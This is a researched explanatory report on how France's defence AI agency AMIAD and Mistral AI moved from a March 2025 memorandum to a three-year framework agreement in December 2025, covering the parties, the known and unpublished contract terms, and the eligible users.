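# The French armed forces and Mistral AI: from the March 2025 memorandum to the December 2025 framework agreement

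## Who are the two parties, and what did each want?

Mistral AI, a French company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models, has a three-year contract to supply the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. The contract began with a memorandum that the company signed on 4 March 2025 with the ministry's defence AI agency, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), according to the ministry's *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). On 16 December 2025 the ministry sent Mistral AI a signed framework agreement, which fixes the terms for later purchases. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* gives that date and the three-year term, citing the ministry's press release. The ministry made the agreement public on 8 January 2026. The agreement gives the armed forces and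 several public bodies attached to the ministry access to the company's models, software and services, according to Marchandon's Reuters report, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

### The agency

AMIAD came out of a ministerial strategy for defence AI. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Le ministère des Armées se dote d'une plateforme d'IA générative multiservices* dates the strategy to January 2024 and its public launch to March. On 8 March 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then minister, told students at the École polytechnique, a military engineering school outside Paris, that he had decided to create the agency. Lecornu (2024), in *Ordre du jour*, compared it with the atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle founded in 1945, which led to the French nuclear deterrent. AMIAD's task was to let France master AI without depending on other powers.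 Lecornu said it would meet some of the forces' needs alone but also had to produce jointly with companies, including small ones, so the plan left room for an outside supplier from the start.

A decree of 23 April 2024 created AMIAD, effective 1 May. Under the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), the agency answers directly to the minister, who chairs the committee that sets AI strategy. Its management and technical staff are at Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany, and its researchers are at Palaiseau, on the École polytechnique campus. It also has an office at Balard in Paris.

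AMIAD relies on the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the ministry's arms procurement agency, for much of its day-to-day operation. The Bruz site stands on DGA premises, DGA staff help with recruitment, and the DGA runs some purchasing procedures on AMIAD's behalf. But the same instruction makes AMIAD's director the ministry's technical authority on defence AI and allows the director to sign defence contracts. These powers made AMIAD a much stronger partner for a private company than a new agency that could only advise would have been.

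Many of the large weapons programmes with an AI component, including a planned combat drone, stayed with the DGA, because AMIAD chose not to take over all the money that the minister had announced for AI. The two bodies still have to coordinate their work. In November 2026 the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses so that military systems could include AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

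Bertrand Rondepierre has led AMIAD since its creation. An engineer by training, he began his career at the DGA and helped the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani prepare the national AI strategy of 2018. He then held management posts at Google Research and later Google Brain, and took part in Google Brain's merger with DeepMind. This account comes from a ministry text that AASSDN, an association of former members of the defence special services, republished as *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026). In October 2026 he was still in post and was gathering European support for a NATO centre on defence AI in Rennes, according to La Lettre's *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026).

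Rondepierre gave the fullest public account of the agency's purpose on 29 January 2025, five weeks before the memorandum, when he appeared before the defence committee of the lower house of parliament. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025), he described his essential mission as making AI a reality for the armed forces and for the ministry's directorates and services. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *L'IA enjeux de défense*, a press kit for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, counts more than 400 uses of AI across the ministry, some only proposed and others already in service. The ministry wanted AMIAD to move more of them beyond the experimental stage.

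Rondepierre sorted these uses into three classes:

- *IA organique* is AI for administration. It serves the ministry as an organisation like any other, in fields such as personnel, health care and finance. AMIAD's example was a chatbot for the whole ministry, delivered in 2024.
- *IA en temps réfléchi* is, roughly, AI for work in which there is time to think. It helps staffs make sense of data and intelligence from the field and run an operation, logistics included. The agency's tools for detecting hostile influence campaigns, with their faked images, video and sound, seem to belong here, although Rondepierre did not assign them to a class.
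- *IA embarquée* is AI built into equipment that has to react in real time, such as missiles and avionics. A gun with aiming assistance for use against drones, which the army had shown at an exercise on the Larzac plateau, is probably the most concrete case he gave.

Lecornu had drawn much the same division in March 2024. The boundaries between the classes are blurry. In the text republished by AASSDN, the middle class has become "AI for operations" and includes help with rapid decisions, which is slightly inconsistent with the idea of having time to think. Administration and staff work are the obvious markets for a company that sells language models, but the memorandum also named robotics and embedded models among its research themes, so the two sides were considering all three classes.

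AMIAD was small for such a programme. It had 105 people at Bruz on 1 January 2025, about fifty of them experts transferred from existing ministry teams, and it aimed for 300 by the end of 2026. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives a similar figure of about a hundred staff in March 2025, and a budget of 300 million euros. Three quarters of the new posts were technical. Rondepierre called this bringing skills back in-house, after decades in which the ministry had preferred to contract work out. The agency would still make only some products itself. It would commission others and develop the rest jointly with partners, because the ministry's data are confidential and cannot circulate freely.

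### The company

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta. All three had met as students at the École polytechnique. Mensch is chief executive. Lample, the chief scientist, signed the memorandum with Rondepierre.

The company's main products are large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A model that does this well can also summarise or translate a report, answer questions about it, or write computer code, and many now accept images too. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step. Mistral Large 2, the company's flagship text model in early 2025, has 123 billion parameters.

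Anyone who holds a model's parameters can run it. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so every question a customer asks goes to the developer's computers. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own machines under a licence. Mistral AI made its name with open-weight models, beginning with Mistral 7B in September 2023. It also sells proprietary models, whose parameters it does not publish. It offered one of these, Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, for installation on customers' own computers.

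Fine-tuning is the usual way to adapt a finished model to a particular trade. The developer or the customer continues training it on a smaller, more specialised set of data, which changes its parameters slightly. For example, a general model might process ordinary business letters well but misinterpret military abbreviations, and training it on examples of correctly handled military documents can reduce those errors. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, but whoever does it needs access to the specialised data, which for an army may be secret.

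Besides its models, Mistral AI sells a chatbot, renamed from Le Chat to Vibe in May 2026, and software and engineering services for organisations. A month after the memorandum, it announced a 100-million-euro partnership with the shipping company CMA CGM. In the French civil administration, the government's digital directorate agreed with the company to test its proprietary models until June 2026, according to the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025).

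Mistral AI's valuation roughly doubled between the memorandum and the framework agreement. It rose from 5.8 billion euros, set in a June 2024 funding round, to about 12 billion after ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, bought an 11% stake in September 2025. A further round in September 2026, in which Samsung Electronics took a stake, valued the company at 21 billion euros. Mistral AI now employs more than 1,000 people, over three times the staff that AMIAD hopes to have at the end of the year.

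### What each side lacked

Rondepierre was fairly open about the agency's weak points. He told the Assemblée nationale that retraining a large language model for defence purposes in a more or less reasonable time would take the whole of the current computer. He spoke some months before the ministry inaugurated its classified supercomputer, Asgard. He also said that the ministry then had to rely on partnerships and on technology held by foreign private companies. One reason for building up skills in-house was to be able to carry on alone if AI models were one day no longer available as open source.

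These remarks suggest an agency that could adapt and check a strong language model but could not afford to build one. Much of its work involved confidential data, which it could not send to a supplier's servers. It therefore needed a model near the front of the field that it could run itself. Rondepierre did not state the need in those words, but it is easy to infer from the remarks.

Rondepierre gave two reasons for choosing Mistral AI: its French roots and its internationally recognized skills. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces made a similar case in March 2025, calling the company one of the world's technological leaders in generative AI and presenting the partnership as a matter of technological sovereignty. The word "roots" was a careful choice, because some of the company's investors are American. The venture capital funds Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz invested in 2023, and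 Microsoft put in a small sum in 2024. If the arrangement makes the ministry more independent, it does so because the company's headquarters and founders are in France and the models run on French state infrastructure, and has little to do with the nationality of the shareholders.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but in early 2025 licensing gave the ministry one reason to sign a contract with Mistral AI. The company's small models came with a permissive licence that allowed almost any use, but the free licence for Mistral Large 2 covered only research, and other uses required a paid one. This reason had become much weaker by the end of the year. On 2 December 2025, two weeks before the notification, the company released its new flagship, Mistral Large 3, under the permissive licence, so the ministry could have run it without paying for a licence. By then the ministry was probably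 buying access to the company's proprietary models, software and engineers. Mistral AI's own announcement suggests this, since Marchandon reported that the company said it would fine-tune models on defence data for operational needs.

Mistral AI's motives are harder to document, because the most explicit account of them comes from its customer. Rondepierre said that AMIAD benefits from Mistral AI's know-how, while the company can tell other clients that it develops products for the armed forces, which he called a mark of seriousness. He added that the company gets unusual problems to work on, since few of its clients deal with satellite images or with hyperspectral imagery, which records many narrow bands of light and can help to tell one material from another. Mistral AI itself has said much less publicly. Its *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral*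 (2026) lists the research themes of the memorandum almost word for word and gives no commercial reason for taking part.

Money presumably mattered to Mistral too. The young company had raised 600 million euros in June 2024 and had to show investors large, lasting customers. Its deal with CMA CGM suggests that it was looking for them, and a ministry is a good one to have. How much the ministry pays is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the revenue or the reputation mattered more to Mistral.

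Both sides also had reasons to keep some distance. Rondepierre told the committee that he was not turning Mistral AI into a defence company, and that drawing AI firms too far into military work would distract them from their original business and benefit no one. He would leave a product to industry if it met his requirements for quality, price and timing; otherwise, his own teams were there to build it. His agency also audits outside tools for security and for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended.

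The ministry has since turned the underlying worry into policy. In June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, a later successor to Lecornu, declared defence AI an essential security interest, which allows faster and more flexible purchasing, and put AMIAD in charge of carrying out the decision. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces wrote in *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) that it must "control the dependencies to which it consents". Mistral AI is one of those dependencies, but it is French, and the ministry could manage without it for a while to the extent that the models run on the ministry's own machines.

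## How did the March 2025 memorandum become a contract?

AMIAD and Mistral AI signed their memorandum on the evening of 4 March 2025, when Sébastien Lecornu, the armed forces minister, opened the agency's research centre at Palaiseau. Bertrand Rondepierre signed for AMIAD and Guillaume Lample for Mistral, in Lecornu's presence. These details come from the Ministère des Armées' press release of that day, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025). It remains the main source for what the two sides agreed, since neither appears to have published the memorandum.

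The day before the signing, the Ministère des Armées sent newsrooms a timetable, *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025). It allotted five minutes of the evening to the signing, between Lecornu's speech and the unveiling of a plaque. It described the purpose as a *rapprochement stratégique*, roughly a strategic drawing-together, and the ministry used the same phrase after the event. Patrick Pérez, head of the Paris AI laboratory Kyutai, was due to speak earlier, so Mistral AI was not the only French developer that AMIAD wanted on the stage.

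Lecornu also announced that the ministry would spend 15 million euros on a defence institute on the École polytechnique campus, and that AMIAD would develop autonomous robots that operate as a pack. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the DGA, also attended and appears in the photograph published with École Polytechnique's *French Minister of the Armed Forces announces the construction of a Defense* (2025). According to the school, both signatories are former students, Rondepierre from the class of 2010 and Lample from the class of 2011, so they may well have overlapped there.

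### Two strands of work

The ministry divided the future collaboration into research and products. The research would cover advanced topics such as multimodal models, robotics, automation and embedded models.

Multimodal models take in more than one kind of data, usually images or sound alongside text. AMIAD could readily apply them to satellite imagery, which Rondepierre had mentioned to deputies in January. In robotics, a language model can translate a spoken or written order into a series of steps for a machine. The robotics theme was close to the robot programme that Lecornu launched the same evening, although the ministry did not connect the two. The ministry also did not define automation, which in Mistral's business usually means software that carries out a chain of office or programming tasks with little supervision.

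Embedded models, which correspond to Rondepierre's *IA embarquée*, have to run on small processors, often without a link to a data centre. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the January hearing, he explained the military interest by telling deputies that jamming in Ukraine was almost permanent, so everything that flies would need some autonomy. He also said that putting algorithms into a submarine or an aircraft was difficult because it required the newer AI companies, the state and the large contractors that build the whole system to work together. The memorandum brought together only the first two. AMIAD and Mistral AI could begin research on embedded models by themselves, but they were unlikely to get one into a fighter aircraft without the manufacturer.

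The product strand was the "industrialisation" of certain products for French defence. In software, this means obtaining security approval for a tool after a successful trial, connecting it to the ministry's networks and keeping it running when thousands of people start to use it. Much of this fell to AMIAD in any case, since Rondepierre had told the committee that the agency handled infrastructure, approvals and information systems for the whole ministry.

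It is not clear whose products these were to be, because the ministry referred only to "certain products" and gave no example. If it meant Mistral AI's own software, the strand was about adapting commercial products to military use, which is close to what the framework agreement later provided. If it meant AMIAD's prototypes, Mistral AI would have been helping the agency finish its own tools.

The setting suited the research strand better, because none of the new centre's three stated aims was about delivering software to the forces. In its press release, the Ministère des Armées listed those aims as developing defence AI in contact with universities and civilian companies, attracting young talent, and raising the ministry's standing through international publications.

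The ministry's press release described the collaboration almost entirely in the future tense, as a "futur partenariat" that "couvrira" (will cover) the two strands. It presented only the beginning of the *rapprochement* as already done. École Polytechnique was similarly cautious in its English account, calling the document a "memorandum of understanding" and what would follow a "future partnership". The ministry announced no price, duration, deliverables or orders.

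The memorandum probably committed the two sides to working together and left purchases for later, but only its text could confirm that. The missing price is weak evidence for this, because the ministry has not disclosed the value of the December contract either, and that contract certainly involves payment. The missing duration is stronger evidence, since the ministry did give one for the contract. The ministry also gave exact details about the new institute in the same press release.

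### When did the partnership begin?

The word "future" is a little odd, because five weeks earlier, in his opening statement on 29 January 2025, Rondepierre had told the committee that AMIAD had established a partnership with Mistral AI. Emmanuelle Hoffman, a deputy from the presidential party, then recalled the minister's announcement that the agency would work with the company, and asked for details of "this future partnership". In his reply, Rondepierre spoke of a "joint programme" and used the present tense to describe what each side gained from it.

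Some joint work may have started before the March memorandum, which then formalised it, or Rondepierre may have been speaking loosely about a plan that both sides had accepted. His use of the present tense slightly favours the first explanation. But he named no result or product, and a director speaking to a parliamentary committee has some reason to make a young agency sound busy.

Hoffman's question shows that the minister had made the partnership public by the end of January. This may explain why L'Usine Nouvelle, a French industry magazine, put the time between the partnership and the contract at about a year. The ministry notified the contract on 16 December 2025, 287 days (about nine and a half months) after the memorandum was signed, and announced it on 8 January 2026, after 310 days (just over ten months). Counted from the January hearing, the intervals are 321 and 344 days. Lecornu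 had announced the partnership before that hearing, so "about a year" is nearly exact if the magazine counted from his announcement. It may instead have counted from the memorandum and rounded up generously.

Mistral AI announced a defence partnership at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but it was with a company, so it was not the start of the agreement with the French armed forces. Helsing (2025), a European defence firm whose products include attack drones, announced on 10 February that it would develop vision-language-action models with Mistral AI. These models take images and an instruction and produce movements for a machine. Lecornu opened a series of conferences on defence AI on the margins of the summit the same day, so the two events are easy to confuse.

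Under the Helsing agreement, Mistral AI was also working towards military robotics with a private partner three weeks before it signed with AMIAD. The two projects involved similar technology, but there is no record of a link between them.

### From March to December 2025

Neither AMIAD nor Mistral AI appears to have reported publicly on their joint work in the nine months after the signing. The research strand has no dated results, and neither side presented a product as the outcome of the second strand. Equally little is publicly known about how the contract was negotiated. Some of the dated events around the partnership probably made the contract easier to conclude, but no official has named any of them as a cause.

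Meanwhile, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces was building its own generative AI tools. About a year after Lecornu launched the defence AI strategy, the ministry announced GenIAl.intradef, a secure platform for everyday staff work. The data and AI centre of its general secretariat for administration had developed the platform with the armed forces staff and the DGA, and AMIAD was one of several bodies that helped bring it into service. The ministry therefore had a general-purpose assistant, built by state employees, before it had a contract with Mistral AI. The contract may have been meant to improve on this platform or to serve needs it did not cover, but nothing published at the time confirms either.

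On 9 September, ASML announced that it was investing 1.3 billion euros in Mistral AI. By coincidence, Emmanuel Macron appointed Lecornu prime minister that evening.

ASML's investment made Mistral AI a safer choice for a contract lasting several years, because a buyer that builds its tools around one supplier needs that supplier to survive. It also gave the company a large European shareholder beside its American ones. Either point would likely appeal to a defence ministry, but the ministry has not publicly said whether it considered them, and the partnership was already half a year old when ASML invested.

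Lecornu, who had watched the signing of the memorandum as minister, had been promoted and no longer ran the ministry by the time of the contract. Catherine Vautrin took over in October, after his first cabinet had lasted only hours. On 15 January 2026 the president greeted a "Madame la ministre des Armées" in his new-year address to the forces (Macron, 2026, *Discours du Président de la République à l'occasion des vœux aux Armées*). The change does not seem to have harmed the partnership. Rondepierre stayed at AMIAD throughout, and Lecornu now headed the government.

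Two reports from Parliament's examination of the 2026 defence budget that autumn cover programme 144, which funds intelligence, early-stage research and defence diplomacy. Rauch (2025), in *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*, lists four milestones for the programme in 2026. One is the construction of the defence institute at the École polytechnique, which Lecornu had announced on the evening of the memorandum and which was now part of the ministry's plans for quantum technology. The partnership with Mistral AI is not on the list. Her breakdown of spending by organisation and scheme has lines for the aerospace research office ONERA and the École polytechnique, but none for AMIAD.

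A month later, on 24 November, senators Allizard and Jourda (2025) reported on the same programme in *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*. They put spending on defence innovation at 1.4 billion euros for 2026, 127 million more than the year before, and said it would support AI, robotics, hypersonics and other technologies. The demonstrators they listed for 2026 included an ocean-going underwater drone and an armed ground robot, but no language model. They mentioned neither AMIAD nor Mistral AI in their account of these priorities.

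The ministry buys equipment for the forces under a different programme from Programme 144, so a software contract would not necessarily appear there. Its absence would not show that deputies and senators were uninformed. The senators did express views that favoured a deal of this kind. They wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown the need to innovate quickly, and they wanted the ministry to simplify its purchasing further. Parliament had not yet adopted the 2026 budget when the ministry notified the contract.

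### The civil-service trial

Between those two reports, on 13 November 2025, another part of the French state put in writing its own arrangement for using Mistral's models. The buyers, funding and computers were different from those in the defence contract, but the arrangement is easy to mistake for a step towards that contract because the supplier is the same and only 33 days separate the two.

The trial belonged to the government's digital directorate, DINUM, and was due to end in June 2026. The document of 13 November, published by the French Ministry of the Economy, is an agreement between two state bodies, and Mistral AI did not sign it. It allows DINUM to spend up to 129,849.19 euros of the ministry's money on the project. This sum is only one ministry's contribution to the cost of the trial, and it does not indicate what the armed forces pay.

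In return, DINUM promised to provide a conversational assistant in the last quarter of 2025, running on Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. It could then add other services that seemed useful, such as reading scanned documents, transcribing speech and helping programmers write code. The models run on a dedicated part of the French provider Outscale's cloud, under SecNumCloud, a security label from the national cybersecurity agency. The civil service was renting protected space from a company, whereas Mistral AI has said its defence products will run on France's own infrastructure.

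The economy ministry's permission to spend ran out on 31 December 2025, six months before the end of the tests, presumably because the money came from that year's budget.

According to Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), Laurent Marcangeli, the minister for the civil service until October 2025, promised a partnership to "equip 10,000 civil servants", with the eventual goal of offering the company's chatbot to all 5.7 million public employees in France. DINUM's trial is probably how that promise was put into practice, although the agreement with the economy ministry contains neither figure.

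The two cases differ most in the order of their steps. DINUM set out to record how officials used the assistant and what they needed, so that the administration could decide what to buy from the middle of 2026. The defence ministry had a three-year contract in place before DINUM's tests ended. It may have done its own testing in private. AMIAD audits outside tools, but it has published no equivalent evaluation of Mistral's models. If the ministry drew on DINUM's experience, it could only have used the first few weeks of it.

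### The memorandum and the contract compared

The ministry gave formal notice of the framework agreement on 16 December but did not announce it publicly until 23 days later. The memorandum had been presented at an evening event in Palaiseau, with a minister, a plaque and invited journalists. Although the contract is far more important, it was announced only through a press release and a statement by Mistral AI on LinkedIn.

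According to Marchandon, the contract builds on the cooperation agreement of March 2025. That description is fair, but it doesn't explain how the agreement led to the contract.

| | Memorandum, 4 March 2025 | Framework agreement, 16 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To start a partnership in defence AI | To let the ministry obtain Mistral AI's products on agreed terms |
| Scope | Research on four named themes; industrialisation of unnamed products | AI models, software and services |
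| Beneficiaries | French defence in general | The armed forces, the ministry's directorates and services, and public bodies attached to it |
| Duration | None announced | Three years |
| Price | None announced | Undisclosed |
| Binding force | No commitment to buy announced | A binding public contract, under which the ministry can place orders |

The relationship changed from a partnership between two teams of engineers to one between a customer and a supplier. In March the ministry wanted to develop advanced technology with Mistral AI, whereas in January it announced access to models, software and services developed by the company. Both ways of working were normal for AMIAD. The contract suggests that Mistral AI met Rondepierre's conditions for buying from industry, at least for the products that it already sold.

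The contract also has more beneficiaries than the memorandum, which had two signatories and referred only vaguely to French defence. It covers the atomic energy commission (CEA), ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service by name. This is an important change for a software company because each of these bodies has its own staff and data. AMIAD's role has grown too. It was one of two partners in March, and now oversees an arrangement that other organisations use.

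The difference in binding force is harder to state exactly without the two texts. French courts judge a document by its content, not its title, so a *protocole d'accord* can be anything from a declaration of goodwill to an enforceable promise. The ministry's talk of a future partnership suggests that the memorandum was closer to a declaration of goodwill. It may still have contained binding duties on side issues such as confidentiality, which would be normal between a defence agency and a company about to work on its problems. It could not guarantee Mistral AI the later contract, because procurement law governs how a ministry chooses a supplier. The framework agreement is a public contract and binds both parties to its terms.

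Industrialisation is the easiest of the March themes to recognise in the contract, although neither side seems to have used the word again in January. Mistral AI promised fine-tuning on defence data, which is a way of turning a general product into a military one. This fits the first reading of "certain products", in which the products were Mistral's own.

Multimodal models, which were a subject for joint research in March, have probably also carried over into the contract, as products the ministry can buy. Army Recognition lists models that work on both text and images among the things the company can offer the ministry. Automation may have carried over as custom agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, which the same article lists. But the article draws partly on Mistral's general catalogue, so it is better evidence of what the company sells than of what the ministry has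 ordered.

Neither account of the January announcement mentions robotics, embedded models or joint research. Army Recognition expected the first uses to be in staff work, such as summarising reports and translating manuals, and argued that the value of the contract for the army lay there "rather than automating lethal action". The joint research may have continued under the memorandum, since nothing suggests that the contract replaced it.

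Mistral AI's website seems to support that idea, but the relevant page may be out of date. On that page, dated 24 April 2026, four months into the contract, the company still wrote in the present tense that it and the ministry were collaborating on all four research themes, and it did not mention the framework agreement. However, its page about the civil service has the same date and describes Marcangeli as a minister, half a year after he left office. Mistral AI seems to have posted older texts together that day. If so, the research page is poor evidence of what the two sides were doing in spring 2026.

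Robotics was absent from the January announcement but had returned as a theme by the end of October 2026. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, interviewed Alain Droniou, AMIAD's deputy director for technical matters, for the French technology site Numerama at that time. The site's summary gives three examples of what the partnership with Mistral AI is for, and one is to "piloter" Pendragon, a robotic unit. Pendragon appears to have grown out of the programme for packs of robots that Lecornu announced on the evening of the memorandum. "Piloter" can mean to steer a machine or to manage a project, which are very different jobs for a language model. The summary also does not distinguish between work under the memorandum and orders under the contract.

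## What does the December 2025 agreement provide?

Neither the ministry nor Mistral AI appears to have published the framework agreement itself. The ministry described it in a press release on 8 January 2026, and the company commented on LinkedIn. Most of what outsiders know about the deal comes from a short Reuters report by Marchandon, published on the day of the announcement, and a longer analysis in Army Recognition, a trade publication on military equipment. Together they give the main terms but omit several that matter to anyone who has to use the software or one day replace it.

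| Term | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 16 December 2025 | Army Recognition, citing the ministry's release |
| Announcement | 8 January 2026, 23 days later | Marchandon; Army Recognition |
| Duration | Three years | Army Recognition |
| End date | Mid-December 2028, if the term runs from notification and nobody extends it | Calculated from the notification date and the duration |
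| Steering | AMIAD | Marchandon; Army Recognition |
| Content | AI models, software and services | Marchandon |
| Users | The armed forces, directorates, services and affiliated public bodies | Marchandon |
| Hosting | "France's own infrastructure" | Mistral AI's statement, in Marchandon |
| Fine-tuning | On defence data, for operational needs | Mistral AI's statement, in Marchandon |
| Value | Undisclosed | Army Recognition |
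| Named models | Unpublished | None |
| Number of users | Unpublished | None |
| Service levels | Unpublished | None |
| Ownership of fine-tuned models | Unpublished | None |
| Exit terms | Unpublished | None |
| Renewal | Unpublished | None |

### Dates and duration

The contract took effect once the ministry had notified the company, so the notification date matters more than the announcement date. There is no public explanation for the 23 days between the two dates, which included the Christmas holidays.

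The evidence for the three-year term is weaker than for the notification date. Army Recognition attributes the date, AMIAD's role and the list of public bodies to the ministry's release, but gives no source for the term. Marchandon doesn't mention a term. Three years is probably right, since Army Recognition was evidently working from the release and had no reason to invent a figure.

If the agreement runs for three years from notification, it ends in mid-December 2028, and almost a third of it has now passed. It could end later if the contract sets a later starting day, or the ministry could leave earlier if the three years consist of a shorter firm period followed by optional renewals.

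### Models, software and services

According to Marchandon, the agreement "enables" the forces and other bodies to use what Mistral AI has developed. This gives them permission to use the products, but does not show that anyone had installed them by January. Army Recognition went further than the announced terms when it wrote in its headline that France "deploys" Mistral AI across its military.

The three kinds of product require different things from the buyer. A model by itself is of little use to a staff officer until engineers build a tool around it and connect it to the right documents. Software here means finished tools, such as a chatbot or a program that reads scanned forms. Services are mainly the working time of Mistral AI's staff. DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) lists access to the company's "teams of scientists and engineers".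 The article names no source, but it is probably a paraphrase of Mistral AI's LinkedIn statement, because the wording is very close.

Access to those teams may be worth as much to AMIAD as the models, because the agency is small and serves a ministry that employs more than 250,000 people.

Army Recognition gives a longer list of products: foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build specialised tools), assistants, custom agents, programming tools, and document-processing tools that extract text, handwriting, tables and images from complicated files. Part of this list comes from the company's general catalogue, so the contract may not include all of it.

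It is also unclear whether the agreement covers models that Mistral AI releases after the notification. This matters over three years because the company went from its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B, to Mistral Large 3 in a little over two, and a product list fixed in December 2025 would be very out of date by 2028. Marchandon's description includes no cut-off date. The civil-service trial allowed for later versions of its model, and the defence contract probably has a similar clause, since a buyer would be unwise to sign without one.

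### What steering by AMIAD means

Marchandon reported that AMIAD will "oversee" the arrangement, while Army Recognition reported that it will "steer" it. Neither account explains what this involves from day to day. The body steering a contract with many users would normally collect their requests, set priorities among them and check that the supplier delivers. This would fit AMIAD's wider role, as AASSDN reports that the agency supervises and coordinates all of the ministry's defence AI projects.

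In practice, it matters whether other parts of the ministry can order from Mistral AI directly or have to go through AMIAD. If every request passes through the agency, it can stop two services from paying for the same tool and apply one set of security checks. It could also become a bottleneck, given its size.

It is equally unclear who handles the purchasing paperwork. The DGA runs some purchasing procedures for AMIAD, but AMIAD is also hiring its own purchasing staff. The Ministère des Armées' job advertisement for a public-procurement buyer at AMIAD, *Acheteur marchés publics F/H*, is open to people with no more than five years' experience.

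### Who may use the agreement

The first group of users is the ministry's armed forces, directorates and services. In ordinary French usage, the forces are the army, the navy and the air and space force. The gendarmerie, whose members are also soldiers, has answered to the interior ministry since 2009, and neither account mentions it. The directorates include the DGA, and the services include the one that runs the military hospitals. The ministry's three intelligence agencies are also directorates by name, but no official has publicly confirmed that they can use the contract.

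The second group consists of public bodies attached to the ministry. Marchandon names three:

- The CEA (Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives) does research on nuclear power and other energy sources, and its military division designs France's nuclear warheads.
- ONERA (Office national d'études et de recherches aérospatiales) is the state's aerospace research office, which studies aircraft, missiles and spacecraft and runs large wind tunnels.
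- SHOM (Service hydrographique et océanographique de la marine) surveys the sea, publishes France's official nautical charts and supplies the navy with data on depths, tides and currents.

These are examples, since Marchandon introduces them with "such as" and Army Recognition with "including". The École polytechnique is also a public body under the ministry's authority and may well qualify, although neither account names it. It is also unclear how much of the CEA the agreement covers. Much of the CEA's work is civilian, from electronics to medical research, and it answers to several ministries. The announced terms do not confine access to its military division, but the contract might.

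Army Recognition expects ONERA to use the products in aeronautical and defence research, SHOM to process hydrographic and geospatial data with them, and the CEA to run large scientific and technical workloads. These are the magazine's own suggestions. Scientists generally use other kinds of software for sonar readings and airflow calculations, so a language model would more obviously help the three bodies with reports and program code.

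The announced users do not include private defence contractors, which could cause difficulties when the ministry wants a Mistral model in a system that a manufacturer builds. The ministry uses other contracts for some of the work of adding AI to such systems. On 10 December 2025, six days before the notification, Airbus (2025) announced a DGA framework contract worth up to 50 million euros to add AI components to weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems. The contract covers information systems delivered by Airbus Defence and Space and Airbus Helicopters, and AMIAD is also working on it. No public information indicates whether Airbus may use Mistral AI's models for this work, or under whose licence.

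### What Mistral AI itself promised

The two promises that journalists repeated most often, French hosting and fine-tuning on defence data, come from Mistral AI. Marchandon's report cites the ministry for the award and the company's LinkedIn statement for both promises. Bertrand Rondepierre, in a much more general remark, said that integrating the company's most advanced solutions would consolidate "our position" and "prepare the armed forces for future challenges". The ministry may have made the same commitments elsewhere, and the contract is unlikely to contradict them, but neither Marchandon nor Army Recognition attributes them to the ministry.

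Mistral AI wrote that its products would run on "France's own infrastructure", which would ensure "full control over critical data and technologies". It did not specify whether the state has to own the computers. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) went further, reporting that the technology would run "entirely" on French systems and not on foreign or commercial cloud platforms. The Mistral AI sentence it then quotes contains neither the word "entirely" nor any mention of commercial clouds. Army Recognition includes private clouds among the possible forms of installation. The ministry will almost certainly insist on its own machines for secret data, but the public wording would allow a looser arrangement for ordinary office work.

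The second promise was to fine-tune models on defence data to provide specific solutions for operational needs. DefenseMirror adds that the company will deploy the resulting applications "at scale", but gives no number. The promise does not specify who will handle the data. Mistral AI's engineers could work on the ministry's premises with security clearances, or AMIAD's staff could run the training themselves with the company's help. Using AMIAD's staff would expose less to the company but require more of the agency's scarce specialists.

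### Terms that other customers have published

Secrecy is normal in defence contracts, but other French buyers of Mistral AI's products have made several of the missing terms public for their own purchases.

The state-owned financial group Caisse des Dépôts announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI in spring 2026. Torregano (2026), in *CDC Partners with Mistral AI*, reported that 19 subsidiaries were taking part, with 40,000 licences at the start and up to 100,000 later. There is no such figure for the armed forces. The list of eligible bodies shows who may use the products but not how many people do, which could be anything from a few hundred specialists to most of the ministry.

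The civil-service trial is the best comparison for named models, because the document behind it (Ministère de l'Économie, 2025) identifies Mistral Medium 3. Under the same document, either signatory can end the arrangement at any time with three months' notice. This shows how simple a published exit clause can be, but it reveals little about the terms Mistral AI accepts from its customers, because both signatories are state bodies.

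EDF (2026), the state-owned electricity company, disclosed still more when it signed a five-year partnership with Mistral AI in May. It covers engineering, maintenance and construction work on EDF's future EPR2 nuclear reactors. EDF will keep ownership of its data, and hosting will be in either a sovereign cloud or EDF's own data centres. As a nuclear operator, EDF also has secrets to protect, but it evidently saw no danger in publishing these terms.

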